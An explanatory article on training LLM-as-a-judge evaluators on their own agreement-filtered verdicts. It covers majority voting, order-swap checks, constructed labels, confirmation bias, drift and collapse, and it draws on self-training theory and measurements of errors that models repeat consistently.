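# Training AI Evaluators on Their Own Agreement-Filtered Judgments: How Errors Are Confirmed and How Drift Is Limited

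## How a judge is trained on its own filtered verdicts

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of other models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly, as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against set rules, criteria or preferences. The judge receives a prompt containing the material and instructions for judging it, and returns a score, a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a statement of which of two answers is better. Much judge training uses this last, pairwise form, on which models and people tend to agree more than they do on scores. The judge usually writes out some reasoning before giving its verdict.

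Before such judges existed, a developer had to choose between experts and formulas to evaluate a summary or a story. Experts are thorough but expensive and not always consistent. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. They are cheap and repeatable but miss most of what makes a story good. A judge costs little more than a formula and can account for meaning and context.

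Developers use judges both to rank models and to train them. To rank two models, they run the same prompts through both and count which one wins more often. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that gets higher rewards. A program can compute the reward for code or arithmetic, but not for an essay or a piece of advice. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes this split. Rule-based checkers handle logic, instruction following and code, while a pairwise judge supplies the reward for uncheckable tasks by comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer. A judge's errors matter more in training than in ranking, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly favours.

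The standard way to train a judge is to collect many human preferences between answers. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the best-known attempt to train one without them, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) argue that human labels are expensive, especially for coding and mathematics, where the annotators have to be experts. The labels also become outdated, because they were given to the answers of older and weaker models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports substantial inconsistency in human judgments. A developer can have another model do the labelling, as in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where a "gold-standard" judge labelled the data for about 164,000 training examples. But this requires a better judge to begin with, and the new judge will tend to learn the old one's errors.

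The judge then labels its own training data. A training label that comes from a model, rather than from a person or an outside check, is called a pseudo-label. Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, so every version of the method includes a filter that discards some of them. The risk of the method depends mostly on which errors the filter can catch.

### One round, step by step

The developer selects a useful subset from a pool of human-written prompts. Suppose one of the selected prompts is "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?"

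The developer now needs two answers of different quality to the prompt. A language model writes an ordinary one: blot the stain, rinse in cold water, use a little wool detergent, dry flat. To get a worse one, Wang and colleagues have the model alter the question slightly and then write a good answer to the altered question. The altered question might be about a white cotton tablecloth, and the answer would be to stretch the fabric over a bowl, pour boiling water through the stain and wash it hot with bleach. That is reasonable advice for cotton but would ruin the jumper. Because the developer knows which answer belongs to which question, the cold-water answer can be labelled as better without anyone reading the pair. This is a constructed label, meaning one that follows from how the case was made.

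Next the judge reads the question and the two answers, in random order, and writes its reasoning and a verdict. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, it does this 15 times per pair. The model picks its words with some randomness, so the verdicts can differ. Suppose 10 verdicts favour the cold-water answer, mostly because heat shrinks wool, and five favour the boiling-water answer because its steps are more detailed.

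The developer then filters the verdicts. If they must match the constructed label, the five for boiling water are discarded. The developer picks one of the other 10 at random and adds it to the training set with its reasoning. If none of the 15 had matched, the pair would have been dropped. The retained share is the fraction of generated cases that pass this filter.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on the surviving examples, which makes it more likely to produce the same reasoning and verdict when given the same prompt. Fine-tuning on thousands of pairs produces a new judge, which supplies the verdicts for the next pass. On the jumper pair, the new judge might get 13 of 15 verdicts right. One pass of generating, labelling, filtering and fine-tuning is a round, and the model before the first round is the seed model.

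Recipes differ in which model each round fine-tunes. Wang and colleagues return to the seed model every round and train it on the newest examples. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a judge of answers about images, continues from the previous round's judge. Restarting from the seed model keeps weight changes from accumulating across rounds, but the new judge can still learn the previous judge's mistakes. The previous judge wrote the new training examples, and they contain any mistakes the filter missed.

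Some recipes instead train the model on pairs of judgments of the same case, one better and one worse. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to pick the better judgment: compare both with the truth, take a majority vote among many judgments, or ask a meta-judge, a model that judges judgments. In Meta-Rewarding, a well-known scheme, a single model writes the answers, judges them and then judges its own judgments, so the meta-judge can easily share the judge's errors.

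Because a verdict has only two possible values, a judge can pass this filter by guessing. A judge that tossed a coin on the jumper pair would have a 99.997% chance of matching the constructed label at least once in 15 tries. The resulting training example would then pair a correct verdict with worthless reasoning. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports a version of this problem and adds a second verifier that cuts the judge's training reward when a right preference rests on flawed logic. Over 200 training steps, the judge with this verifier did better than the one without it by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. The gain is modest and comes from one developer's internal model, but it suggests that checking only the verdict lets some bad reasoning through.

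### What the verdict has to agree with

Writers use "consistency" and "agreement" for several quite different filters. These filters give different results when the judge is mostly wrong. Suppose the seed model is often wrong about wool, and 11 of its 15 verdicts on the jumper pair favour boiling water.

| The verdict must agree with | What happens to the jumper pair | Information from outside the judge |
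| --- | --- | --- |
| the judge's other verdicts | "Boiling water is better" wins the vote, and the pair enters training with that label | None |
| its verdict after the answers swap places | The judge picks boiling water in both orders, and the pair enters training with the wrong label | None about the answers, only the rule that order should not matter |
| a constructed label | The 11 wrong verdicts go, and one of the four right ones enters training | How the developer made the pair |

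Developers usually check a verdict against the judge's other verdicts by taking a majority vote, so the most common verdict among several samples becomes the label. *Semantic Voting* (2025) traces the idea to a question-answering method in which a model produces many answers and gives the most frequent one. Researchers then used the vote to select training data, and later to compute rewards in reinforcement learning. Voting works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters. A program can't do this for essays, but it can for verdicts such as "A is better", so a developer can take votes on a judge's verdicts even when the judge is comparing essays.

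Voting corrects a judge's occasional mistakes on questions it usually gets right, but when the judge is usually wrong, the wrong verdict wins the vote and becomes a training label. The amount of agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is and has nothing to do with whether the verdict is correct. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Self-agreement figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is also reported.

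The swap filter targets position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Repeated sampling cannot find this bias if the order stays fixed. As Norman and colleagues note, a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. They tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that showed a milder form of this pattern. Both scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdict on repeated runs, yet across pairs shown in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time for Qwen and about 62% for Gemini, where an unbiased judge would give 50%. The runs used temperature 0, which makes repeated verdicts most likely. The swap therefore catches errors that a vote would miss, but it does not test whether the judge has its facts right, such as whether hot water ruins wool.

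Only the constructed label indicates which answer is better, so it serves as a kind of anchor, meaning information from outside the current judge that keeps its labels from drifting. Human labels and checkable results are stronger anchors. A constructed label is only as good as the construction. If the model's "good" answer also recommended hot water, the label on the jumper pair would be close to meaningless. Constructed labels also cover only the flaws that the spoiling procedure produces. The filter drops any pair on which all 15 verdicts are wrong, so it neither teaches the judge its worst errors nor corrects them.

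Real training recipes often combine filters. Lin and colleagues make pairs in two ways. For captions and other long answers, the model plants errors in one version, such as changing a downtown of modern skyscrapers to a suburb of colonial buildings. They cannot confirm that the original caption is accurate, and assume only that the altered one is worse. For questions with short answers, the model answers many times. The most common answer becomes the "better" one if it appears at least five times, and a different answer drawn at random becomes the "worse" one. The judge then compares each pair in both orders, and the pair is kept only if the judge picks the "better" answer both times.

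Lin and colleagues treat the preferred answer as known by construction in both cases. This overstates what is known about the short answers, where the label is only a majority vote. If the model misreads a picture the same way every time, the misreading becomes the "better" answer, and the filter discards the verdicts that correctly reject it. For comparison, they also built pairs from the true answers in the original datasets, which provide a full anchor.

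### Blind spot, confirmation, drift and collapse

Four easily confused terms describe different problems, and a judge can have one without the others.

A blind spot is a kind of case that the judge gets wrong in the same way nearly every time. For example, a judge has a blind spot about washing wool if it favours the hot-water answer in 19 of 20 samples on question after question about it. A seed model can have blind spots before any self-training.

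Confirmation means that a judge becomes surer of an error because it was trained on its own wrong labels. Suppose the seed model favours boiling water for the jumper in 12 of 20 samples. A majority vote makes that preference the label, and after training on it, the model favours boiling water in 19 of 20. The majority verdict is the same, but the number of dissenting samples has fallen from eight to one, which can make the error harder for a later filter to detect.

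Drift is a change over rounds in a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of cases that greater accuracy does not explain. For example, suppose a developer keeps 200 pairs out of training. The seed model prefers the longer answer in 52% of them, and after five rounds the judge prefers it in 70%, but it agrees with the human labels on those pairs exactly as often as before. A judge that changes many verdicts because it now gets more of them right has not drifted, so the verdicts alone cannot establish drift.

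Collapse is an end state in which a judge's outputs agree almost perfectly and no longer depend on the case. For example, a judge might always write "the first answer is better." Its self-agreement would be 100%, and a majority-vote filter would retain all of its verdicts. Wang and colleagues expect the training set to grow as their judge improves, which is reasonable when verdicts have to match constructed labels. When verdicts only have to match each other, collapse could also make the training set grow. The swap filter would reject every verdict from the judge in this example, because it prefers a different answer each time the order is swapped.

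"Confirmation bias" has a second meaning in work on judges. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) use it for judges that give way to a hint within a single case. One false note in the prompt overturned up to 40% of a tool-using judge's correct verdicts. This effect involves no training, and the same judge gets the case right without the note. Confirmation across training rounds is in the judge's weights, and changing the prompt may not remove it.

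### Older self-training systems

The problem is much older than AI judges. Programs that learned to extract facts from text by starting with a few examples and then training on their own output suffered from semantic drift, in which labelling errors accumulated until a category no longer meant what it had at the start. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon University program that read web pages around the clock, is an instructive example because it had an agreement filter that failed.

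In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components proposed new facts. NELL accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. Accepted facts became training data for the next round. The design relied on the components making unrelated mistakes, so that two would seldom be wrong about the same thing.

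NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. From web pages that mentioned cookies, the component that learned phrases picked up the pattern "X are enabled in", which is about browsers. It then used the pattern to propose "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites store on a computer, as a baked good. A second component, which used the form of words, gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies". Because the two components agreed, NELL accepted the error as a fact. The components seemed independent, but they made the same mistake because both had learned from the same classification of cookies. NELL at that stage never withdrew an accepted fact, so the error remained available as a training example.

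Over 67 days NELL accepted 242,453 facts. Carlson and colleagues checked 100 facts from each third of the run and estimated that 90% were correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. They say accuracy fell because the easy facts come first and because NELL "makes mistakes that lead to learning to make additional mistakes". They did not measure how much each contributed, so the fall from 90% to 57% is only an upper limit on the damage from self-training.

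The term "confirmation bias" comes from image classification, which also provides a cleaner experiment. When only a few images have labels, a common approach is to let the network label the rest and train on the result. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) adopted the existing term and defined it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. The paper also measured the network's certainty in its wrong predictions, which rose sharply during training.

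Arazo and colleagues' remedy was to include true labels in every training batch. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the network 500 true labels. The network trained on batches of 100 images, and with so few true labels, only about one image per batch had one. The other 99 pulled the network towards its own guesses. The researchers therefore required at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch, repeating the same 500 as often as necessary. This cut the error rate from 52.44% to 35.08%. In a network that already used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels to reduce overconfidence, the error rate fell from 32.10% to 13.68%.

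With 4,000 true labels, the same rule lowered the error rate only slightly, from 7.16% to 6.90%, presumably because the ordinary batches already held enough true labels. With 500 labels, the network had a higher error rate at 64 labelled images per batch (19.40%) than at 16.

*Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) studies a loop closer to the one used for judges, in which a "teacher" network labels images, a "student" trains on them, and the student becomes the next teacher. Many such loops keep only the labels to which the teacher gives a high probability. But networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers, so this filter has the same flaw as a vote among a judge's own verdicts.

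Whether the loop helped depended on how good the first teacher was. On CIFAR-10, a teacher with 83.66% accuracy led to students with 86.85%. On the harder CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, the teacher reached 63.9% and the best student over three rounds only 62.24%, so self-training made the classifier worse. When each student started from the best earlier weights instead of from scratch, the best accuracy rose to 65.86%. All these classifiers trained on thousands of true labels in every round, which limits drift more than training on a judge's own verdicts alone.

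## What theory predicts when labels are filtered by agreement

Self-training improved Radhakrishnan and colleagues' image classifiers on one dataset and made them worse on a harder one. A theory of the method has to account for both results. The argument that an agreement filter confirms a judge's errors has four premises:

1. The judge has blind spots.
2. The filter passes these cases, because it checks only whether the verdicts match each other.
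3. Training on these cases makes the judge surer of the wrong verdict.
4. The surer judge supplies the labels for the next round.

If all four premises are true, later rounds will not remove the error, and fewer and fewer verdicts will contradict it. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Objections to the premises

Blind spots matter only if a judge's errors repeat, and many errors may be random. If a judge were right 70% of the time on every pair, the majority of 15 verdicts would be right 95% of the time, and training on the majority label would mostly remove noise. Some errors surely are like this, or voting would never help. But as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, when one model labels data for another, its errors depend on the inputs rather than being added at random by an outside process. A judge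 that samples its verdicts probably makes both kinds of error, in proportions that can only be found by measurement.

The premise about the filter is false for some filters. A sound constructed label exposes a repeated error, and the swap filter catches position bias. Even where verdicts only have to match each other, the reasoning before a verdict might reveal that it is wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, split a model's written reasoning into steps and checked which of its sampled final answers had the highest probability under the model at each step. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the answer the model eventually gave was already the most likely at 82% of steps when it was correct, but at only 24% when it was wrong.

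A filter could use that gap to reject some confident mistakes. However, Zhang and colleagues concentrated on prompts to which the model gave several different answers, whereas a model nearly always gives the same answer when it has a blind spot. The signal could therefore be weakest on blind spots, where it would be most useful. They also studied models that solve problems, and the gap may not be as wide for judges.

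The best objection is that training may correct some of a judge's wrong labels, because what the judge learns from one pair changes its verdicts on similar pairs. If most of its labels about wool are right, it may be unable to fit the few wrong ones without getting other pairs wrong, and training may then correct them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, and later Lang and colleagues, proved theorems about when this happens. Much of the disagreement over confirmation is about whether a judge's blind spots meet the conditions of those theorems.

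The developer can stop after one round or restart the next from the seed model, though the previous judge still writes the labels. A better reply is that once all the verdicts on a pair agree, another round has nothing left to change on that pair. The four premises therefore imply that an error will persist, but not that it will spread. It will spread only if the judge also applies the mistake to new kinds of case, as NELL did when it extended its mistake about cookies to browser files.

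### A worked example with 100 pairs

A hypothetical judge compares 100 pairs of answers. It is right with probability 0.9 on 60 easy pairs, 0.5 on 25 split pairs and 0.1 on 15 blind-spot pairs. On average, a single verdict is right 68% of the time (54 + 12.5 + 1.5). The developer samples 15 verdicts on each pair, keeps the pair if at least 12 agree, and uses the majority verdict as the label.

On an easy pair, the chances of exactly 12, 13, 14 and 15 right verdicts are 12.9%, 26.7%, 34.3% and 20.6%, so the filter keeps about 94% of easy pairs. On a blind-spot pair, the same chances apply to wrong verdicts, so the filter also keeps about 94% of these pairs, with the wrong label. It keeps only 3.5% of split pairs.

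| Kind of pair | Number | Chance that a verdict is right | Pairs kept | Kept with the right label | Chance right after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 60 | 90% | 56.7 | 56.7 | 100% |
| Split | 25 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Blind spot | 15 | 10% | 14.2 | 0.0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 68% | 71.7 | 57.1 | 72.5% |

The filter keeps about 72 pairs, and about 80% of their labels are right, compared with 68% for single verdicts. Almost all of this improvement comes from dropping the split pairs. But dropping them also raises the share of blind-spot pairs, from 15% of all pairs to about 20% of the training data.

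A stricter filter would not make the labels more accurate. If the developer required 15 matching verdicts out of 15, only about 15 pairs would pass, and their labels would still be 80% right. Easy pairs and blind-spot pairs pass at the same rate however strict the filter is, so the ratio between them stays at four to one.

The last column of the table assumes that the judge learns to imitate the kept labels perfectly and that its verdicts on split pairs don't change. Its accuracy on 100 new pairs with the same mix is then 72.5%. It gains six right verdicts on the easy pairs, where it used to be wrong one time in ten, and loses one and a half on the blind-spot pairs, where it used to be right one time in ten. In both cases, training replaces an occasional dissenting verdict with the majority verdict, which corrects errors where the majority is right and confirms them where it is wrong. Average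 accuracy rises because this judge is confidently right on four times as many pairs as it is confidently wrong on.

In the next round, the filter keeps about 76 pairs, and about 80% of their labels are still correct. Further rounds change almost nothing. A developer without human labels would see more agreement and a higher retained share. Both are partly good news, because the judge did improve, but neither number distinguishes the easy pairs from the blind-spot pairs.

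After one round of training on verdicts filtered by self-agreement, the judge also no longer produces any right verdicts on the blind-spot pairs, a loss that barely affects its average accuracy. Before training, a developer who sampled 15 verdicts on one of these pairs had a 79% chance of getting at least one right verdict. By using constructed labels to identify the right verdicts, the developer could have included about 12 of the 15 blind-spot pairs in training with correct labels and reasoning. A better filter introduced after that round would have no right verdicts on these pairs to select.

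These figures depend on the assumption about split pairs. If what the judge learned from the easy pairs helped it judge 80% of the split pairs correctly, its overall accuracy would be 80%. If it was misled by what it learned from the blind-spot pairs, its accuracy on split pairs would have to fall from 50% to 32% before the overall gain disappeared.

### Why a majority-vote reward favours the likeliest answer

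In reinforcement learning, a developer can reward a model directly for agreeing with itself. The model gives several answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 during training, whether or not that answer is correct. They note that, in the extreme case, a model could answer "0" to every mathematics problem and still receive the full reward.

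For simplicity, the proof assumes that the penalty for moving away from the original model is small, that training proceeds in tiny, noise-free steps, and that the model is "tabular", meaning it has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt. A tabular model learns each prompt in isolation, so right labels on one pair can never correct a wrong label on another. The proposition therefore doesn't rebut the objection that similar pairs correct each other, because its assumptions rule this out.

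He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how quickly the probability grows. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means that the model trains without the true answers.) Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. If training fully optimised the reward at each step, the odds of the majority answer would change like this:

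new odds = old odds × e^(1/β), where odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that β is 1 and that a judge prefers boiling water for the wool jumper in 60% of samples, or odds of 1.5 to 1. One full step raises that share to 80%, a second to 92%, and a third to 97%. A smaller β makes the rise faster. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction.

The formula uses the current model as the reference at every step. If the developer kept the seed model as the reference throughout, the same algebra would allow only one multiplication, and the jumper preference would stop at 80%. In principle, a strong penalty tied to the seed model therefore limits confirmation, but it equally limits what the judge can gain on easy pairs. In practice, developers often set the penalty very low. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001 in their training, which makes the ceiling indistinguishable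 from 100%.

He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 at a geometric rate if the majority answer never changes and every update makes meaningful progress towards it. The remaining probability of dissent then eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor each step. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so the evidence for them matters more than the proof. He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, and sampled 1,024 answers at every step. Over 50 steps, the probability of the majority answer rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%, and the majority answer did not change on any problem.

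With fewer samples, the majority verdict can be wrong even when the judge is right more often than not. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a pair, a majority of 15 verdicts will be wrong about 21% of the time. On an evenly split pair, chance decides which verdict wins, and training can then make the judge give that verdict consistently. This makes a plain majority-vote reward riskier than a filter that requires 12 matching verdicts out of 15. The filter discards nearly all of the 25 split pairs in the worked example, while a majority-vote reward trains the judge on all of them and could turn about half into new confident mistakes. Accuracy would again be 72.5%, but the judge would now consistently give the wrong verdict on about 27 pairs instead of 15.

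### Sharpening and the Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues call this effect sharpening because training concentrates probability on answers the model already prefers. They extend the account to rewards based on the model's confidence in a single answer. Whether sharpening helps depends on whether the model tends to be right when it is confident. Their experiments all test models that solve problems, mainly in mathematics, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

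In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on each of 25 mathematics problems separately for 100 passes, with a reward for confidence. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct on only three problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred. This is close to the assumption in the 100-pair example, although the small sample leaves the rate of reversals quite uncertain.

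In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model, again one problem at a time, on six problems where the most highly rewarded answer was mostly wrong. The model grew more confident in its mistakes, yet its answers to two problems it had never trained on went from wrong to right. The same two had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were favourable test cases. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the tabular assumption. Training on a wrong answer can make a model favour its best guess more strongly across problems, which helps wherever that guess is right.

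Stability also depended on the amount of data. With a majority-vote reward and 600 training steps in every run, the model remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but on sets of 512 or more its reward rose as its accuracy fell. He and colleagues repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same pattern. They then chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, every majority label in training confirmed a wrong answer, but the model still improved on two separate mathematics tests.

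Their explanation is that a small set leads the model to memorise a few answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. They report that the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Self-trained judges are usually trained on thousands of pairs, and on the full set of about 17,000 problems, even the most stable settings that He and colleagues found led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

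They measure this pattern with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the rate at which the vote gives the same reward as the true answer would. A model whose confidence is a good guide to correctness should take longer to collapse. In a preliminary comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while the reward accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained further on reasoning, stayed above 80% throughout.

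He and colleagues then measured seven models from three families, with settings chosen to make them collapse quickly. The models lasted 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training on all seven. It could be an efficient way to choose a seed model, though seven models is a small sample for establishing a correlation.

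This measure has two problems when used for judges. It needs true labels, although He et al. say it doesn't, because reward accuracy compares the vote with the true answer. Only the training can run without them. The 1% threshold is also wrong for a choice between two verdicts. A judge that had collapsed completely and always picked the first answer would still be right on about half of all randomly ordered pairs, so its accuracy would never fall to the threshold.

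### When training corrects wrong labels

Wei and colleagues study a new model that trains on another model's pseudo-labels. Their theorem depends on which examples count as neighbours, meaning that small changes to each could produce nearly the same thing. For pictures, the change might be a slight shift or crop. For a judge, it might be a rewording of the same pair. The theorem has four conditions:

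- In every class, fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong.
- Any group of examples no larger than the wrongly labelled part of a class has a big neighbourhood, more than three times the size of the group.
- Neighbours hardly ever belong to different classes.
- The new model fits the pseudo-labels as well as it can while also giving neighbours the same label.

Wei and colleagues call the requirement about neighbourhoods expansion. Let c be the expansion factor, which has to be above 3, and let μ be the small share of examples that have a near-copy in another class. The theorem then guarantees:

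new model's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If 15% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, c is 5 and μ is zero, the new model's error is at most 7.5%. If μ is 1%, the limit rises to 10%. When c is barely above 3, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

This follows from a counting argument. If the new model copied a large group of wrong labels, it would also have to give the wrong label to all of the group's neighbours, because it treats neighbours alike. Expansion ensures that the neighbours with correct pseudo-labels outnumber the group. Copying the errors would therefore make the model contradict more pseudo-labels than it matched, so it fits the data better by correcting them.

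Whether the theorem helps a judge depends on where the judge's errors lie. In the 100-pair example, about 20% of the kept labels are wrong, which is well below a third. But suppose the judge is wrong about wool in general. The neighbours of a wool pair are other wool pairs, which also have wrong labels. The errors then have almost no neighbours outside their own group, so expansion fails and the theorem no longer applies. If the judge were wrong about wool only when the bad answer was longer, wool pairs with short bad answers would have correct labels, and training could spread the correction from them. The theorem therefore applies much better to errors scattered among correct labels than to blind spots, which are by definition whole kinds of case.

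Wei and colleagues also prove a result for training without pseudo-labels, where the model only has to treat neighbours alike and use every class often enough. Under similar conditions, it sorts the examples into nearly the right groups, but the training doesn't determine which class name belongs to which group. If a judge had the names "better" and "worse" swapped, it would reverse every preference. Consistency can therefore help a judge find the boundary between better and worse answers, but the judge needs other information to identify the better side.

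Lang and colleagues extend this work to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a more capable model learns from a less capable one. They assume that the new model treats most pairs of neighbours alike, rather than every pair. In their account, the new model corrects its teacher's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional errors.

They tested the idea on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a simple classifier that worked from a language model's numerical summary of each review. Among the negative reviews that the rule had labelled, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4% in the worst of five training runs. Among the positive reviews, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. Expansion was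 much higher for the negative reviews (0.85 against 0.50, on a scale that differs from Wei and colleagues'), so the theorem predicted that the student would correct some of the rule's errors on negative reviews but did not guarantee any correction on positive ones.

The choice of student also matters. Lang and colleagues note that a student that counted words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and so reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes. A judge that trains on its own verdicts is in much the same position, because the seed model already represents its own mistakes and can easily reproduce them. A larger or differently trained model that learned from the same verdicts would have a better chance of correcting them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the theorem and traces the correction to "overlap" examples, which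 contain both a pattern that the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can learn.

Other guarantees have similar limits. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the field, describes one proof that self-training converges to the truth and another that it doesn't harm a classifier trained on labelled data. The first requires a suitable starting point and enough unlabelled examples, and the second also makes an assumption about the data. A developer can't easily check such conditions from the judge's verdicts. Lang and colleagues had to know which of the rule's labels were wrong to estimate expansion in the film reviews, and a developer who knew which of a judge's labels were wrong could correct them directly.

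### What a model converges to under an imperfect verifier

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a separate verifier, which also makes mistakes, decides which examples to keep instead of the judge. The setting is linear regression, where a model estimates a set of unknown numbers from noisy data. In each round, the model generates new data from its current estimate, the verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the model makes a fresh estimate from the accepted points. The verifier has its own estimate of the true values, called its knowledge centre, and accepts points close enough to what this estimate predicts.

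In the short run, filtering reduces random error but can pull the estimate towards the verifier's mistakes. The model improves if the first effect is larger. In the long run, the estimate converges to the verifier's knowledge centre, even if that differs from the truth. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the endpoint.

An example with a single number shows why early gains can reverse. Let the true value be 10 and the verifier's centre 10.5. A model that starts at 13 improves as training moves it to 10.5, and its error falls from 3 to 0.5. If it passes close to 10 on the way, its error will be lowest before training ends. A model that starts at 10.2 gets worse, because its error rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The developer's gain therefore depends on whether the verifier is better than the starting model.

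Yi and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image generator trained on 500 real images of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly over the same number of rounds. They report that experiments with a small news-summarising language model also fit the theory.

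By analogy, a judge trained on constructed labels should move towards whatever the construction labels as better. Any resulting bias is at least stable, and a developer can find it by inspecting the construction. Under a self-agreement filter, however, the judge is its own verifier. Its knowledge centre starts at the seed model's majority verdicts and can move whenever training changes them.

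## Measurements of errors that agreement cannot reveal

An agreement filter removes a judge's random errors and keeps its repeated ones, so its value depends on what share of the errors are random. Researchers can measure this without training a model, by asking a fixed model the same question many times and counting how often its wrong answers match. These counts test the first two premises of the argument for confirmation, which are that judges have blind spots and that the filter passes them. Most of the counts come from models answering exam or trivia questions, where the right answer is known. Fewer studies have measured judges comparing two answers, and their results conflict.

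### Wrong answers that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. To test for this, they took the model's most likely answer, drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, and required all 16 to mean the same thing. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models, the largest about 70 times the size of the smallest. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, which a vote could have removed anyway, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

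Agreement between samples did not help detect self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that treats an answer as suspect when repeated samples differ in meaning. With Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 88% of the time if the error varied between samples, but 46% of the time if the error was self-consistent (chance is 50%). A classifier that read the model's internal activations scored 79% on the self-consistent errors, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the model's answers don't show.

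The share of errors that repeat across samples varies a lot between models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) drew eight samples per financial question from three small models. Qwen3-8B was unanimous and wrong on 19% of its answers, Gemma-2-9B on 14% and Llama-3.1-8B on 5%. Qwen was the most accurate (69.9%) and Llama the least (60.1%), so about 63% of Qwen's errors were unanimous, compared with about 13% of Llama's.

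Stronger models look more like Qwen. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. Despite the title, the models answered questions rather than judging answers. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 for consistency, where 1 means identical answers. The share was 48% on an entry-level analyst exam, 59% on the next level of that exam, and 83% on free-form calculations from financial tables.

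A filter that kept only answers scoring 0.8 or more would have retained 90% of them and cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. That is a real gain, but most of the errors would still have passed. A stricter filter would have done little more. Consistent wrong answers made up 5.24% of all answers at a threshold of 0.8 and 5.05% at a threshold of 1. (The second figure is probably too high. The paper also reports that only 78% of the consistent errors were identical across every variant, which would give about 4%.)

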